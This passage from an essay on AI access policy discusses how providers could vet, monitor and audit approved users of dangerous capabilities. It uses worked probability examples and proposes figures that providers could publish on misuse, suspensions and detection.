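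AI providers are in a worse position than laboratories to monitor approved users. They see what a user types but not whether that person has become angry, secretive or desperate. An employer may notice, so a provider could require approved organisations to give staff a confidential way to raise concerns, and to report serious ones. It could also set an expiry date for approvals, as the FBI does, and check at renewal whether the person still has the same job.

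### Conduct compared with prediction

A user's conduct can be far stronger evidence than a risk score. In the scheme with 100,000 applicants, the vetting flagged 80% of misusers and 10% of harmless people, so a flag multiplied the odds that an applicant was a misuser by eight. Suppose half of misusers appear to attack a server without permission, but only one harmless user in 10,000 does. Seeing an approved user do this multiplies the odds that they are a misuser by 5,000. Those odds were about 1 to 45,000 after vetting, so they rise to about 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

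Even then, the user is probably innocent and may have a testing contract that the provider has not seen. But a 10% risk justifies suspending access for a day while someone calls the server's owner. The call may confirm whether the test was authorized, whereas the provider has no similar way to check whether a person with a high risk score will commit a crime next year.

Acting on conduct is also fairer by Duff's standard, since users lose access only because of something they did. OpenAI's terms allow steps short of termination, including requesting more documents and adding conditions on use, which suit cases where the evidence is worrying but incomplete. Users who dispute the facts should be able to appeal.

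The drawback of monitoring is that evidence of misuse may arrive only after an attack. If a criminal plans to attack 20 companies, one a week, and the provider cuts off access after the third attack, it prevents the other 17. But if the criminal plans a single attack on a power grid, cutting off access afterwards is too late to prevent it.

Monitoring can stop even a single catastrophic act if the preparations are visible and slow. A provider may have more time to intervene in biology than in cybersecurity, because it could alert the authorities during the weeks or months of laboratory work. But suspending an account does not take back an answer that the user has already copied, and an attacker may need only one or two answers that a weaker model would not have given.

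For the few capabilities where one use could be catastrophic, a provider has to act before any misuse happens. To avoid relying wholly on predictions of users' character, it could keep the number of users very small, or have the software wait until a second approved person confirms a particular job. Two people could still conspire, and the wait would annoy a team with an urgent test, but an insider or a thief with one stolen login could no longer run the job alone.

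### What a scheme should record and publish

A provider needs a lasting record of each approval: the access level, the evidence behind it, who made the decision and when the approval expires. The record is short and contains no conversations, so the provider can keep it for years with little risk to privacy. When something goes wrong, investigators can use it to see whether the applicant lied, someone stole the account, or an approved user shared the account or turned to crime, since each problem needs a different fix.

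Besides its figures on refusals and appeals, a provider could publish the following for each access level:

| Figure | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Approved users and how long they have had access | How much use lies behind a low count of misuse |
| Share of that use the provider can monitor | How much misuse could have gone unseen |
| Confirmed cases, by type of failure | Whether vetting, account security or conduct is the main problem |
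| Who discovered each case | Whether the provider's monitoring works or others find the misuse first |
| Time from first misuse to loss of access | How much damage a misuser can do before the provider acts |
| Suspensions later reversed | How often monitoring harms innocent users |

The second figure matters because finding no misuse only puts an upper bound on how common misuse is among the users the provider could observe.

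A provider that knew who discovered each case could also roughly estimate how much misuse nobody found. Suppose its monitoring identifies 12 misusers in a year, victims and police identify 10, and 6 people are on both lists. The monitoring caught 6 of the 10 people whom outsiders found, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all misusers, there were 12 / 0.6 = 20 of them. The two lists together name 16, so 4 went undetected. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count in full. It assumes that the two lists are independent, but a careful attacker is likely to escape both, so the true number would probably be higher.

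A provider can test how well its monitoring works more directly by hiring testers to imitate misuse from approved accounts, on systems built for the purpose, and publishing how many attempts it caught and how quickly. It should keep the details of missed attempts private until it has fixed the weakness. At the highest access level, where reporting a single suspension could identify a customer, an outside evaluator could inspect the full records and confirm the totals.
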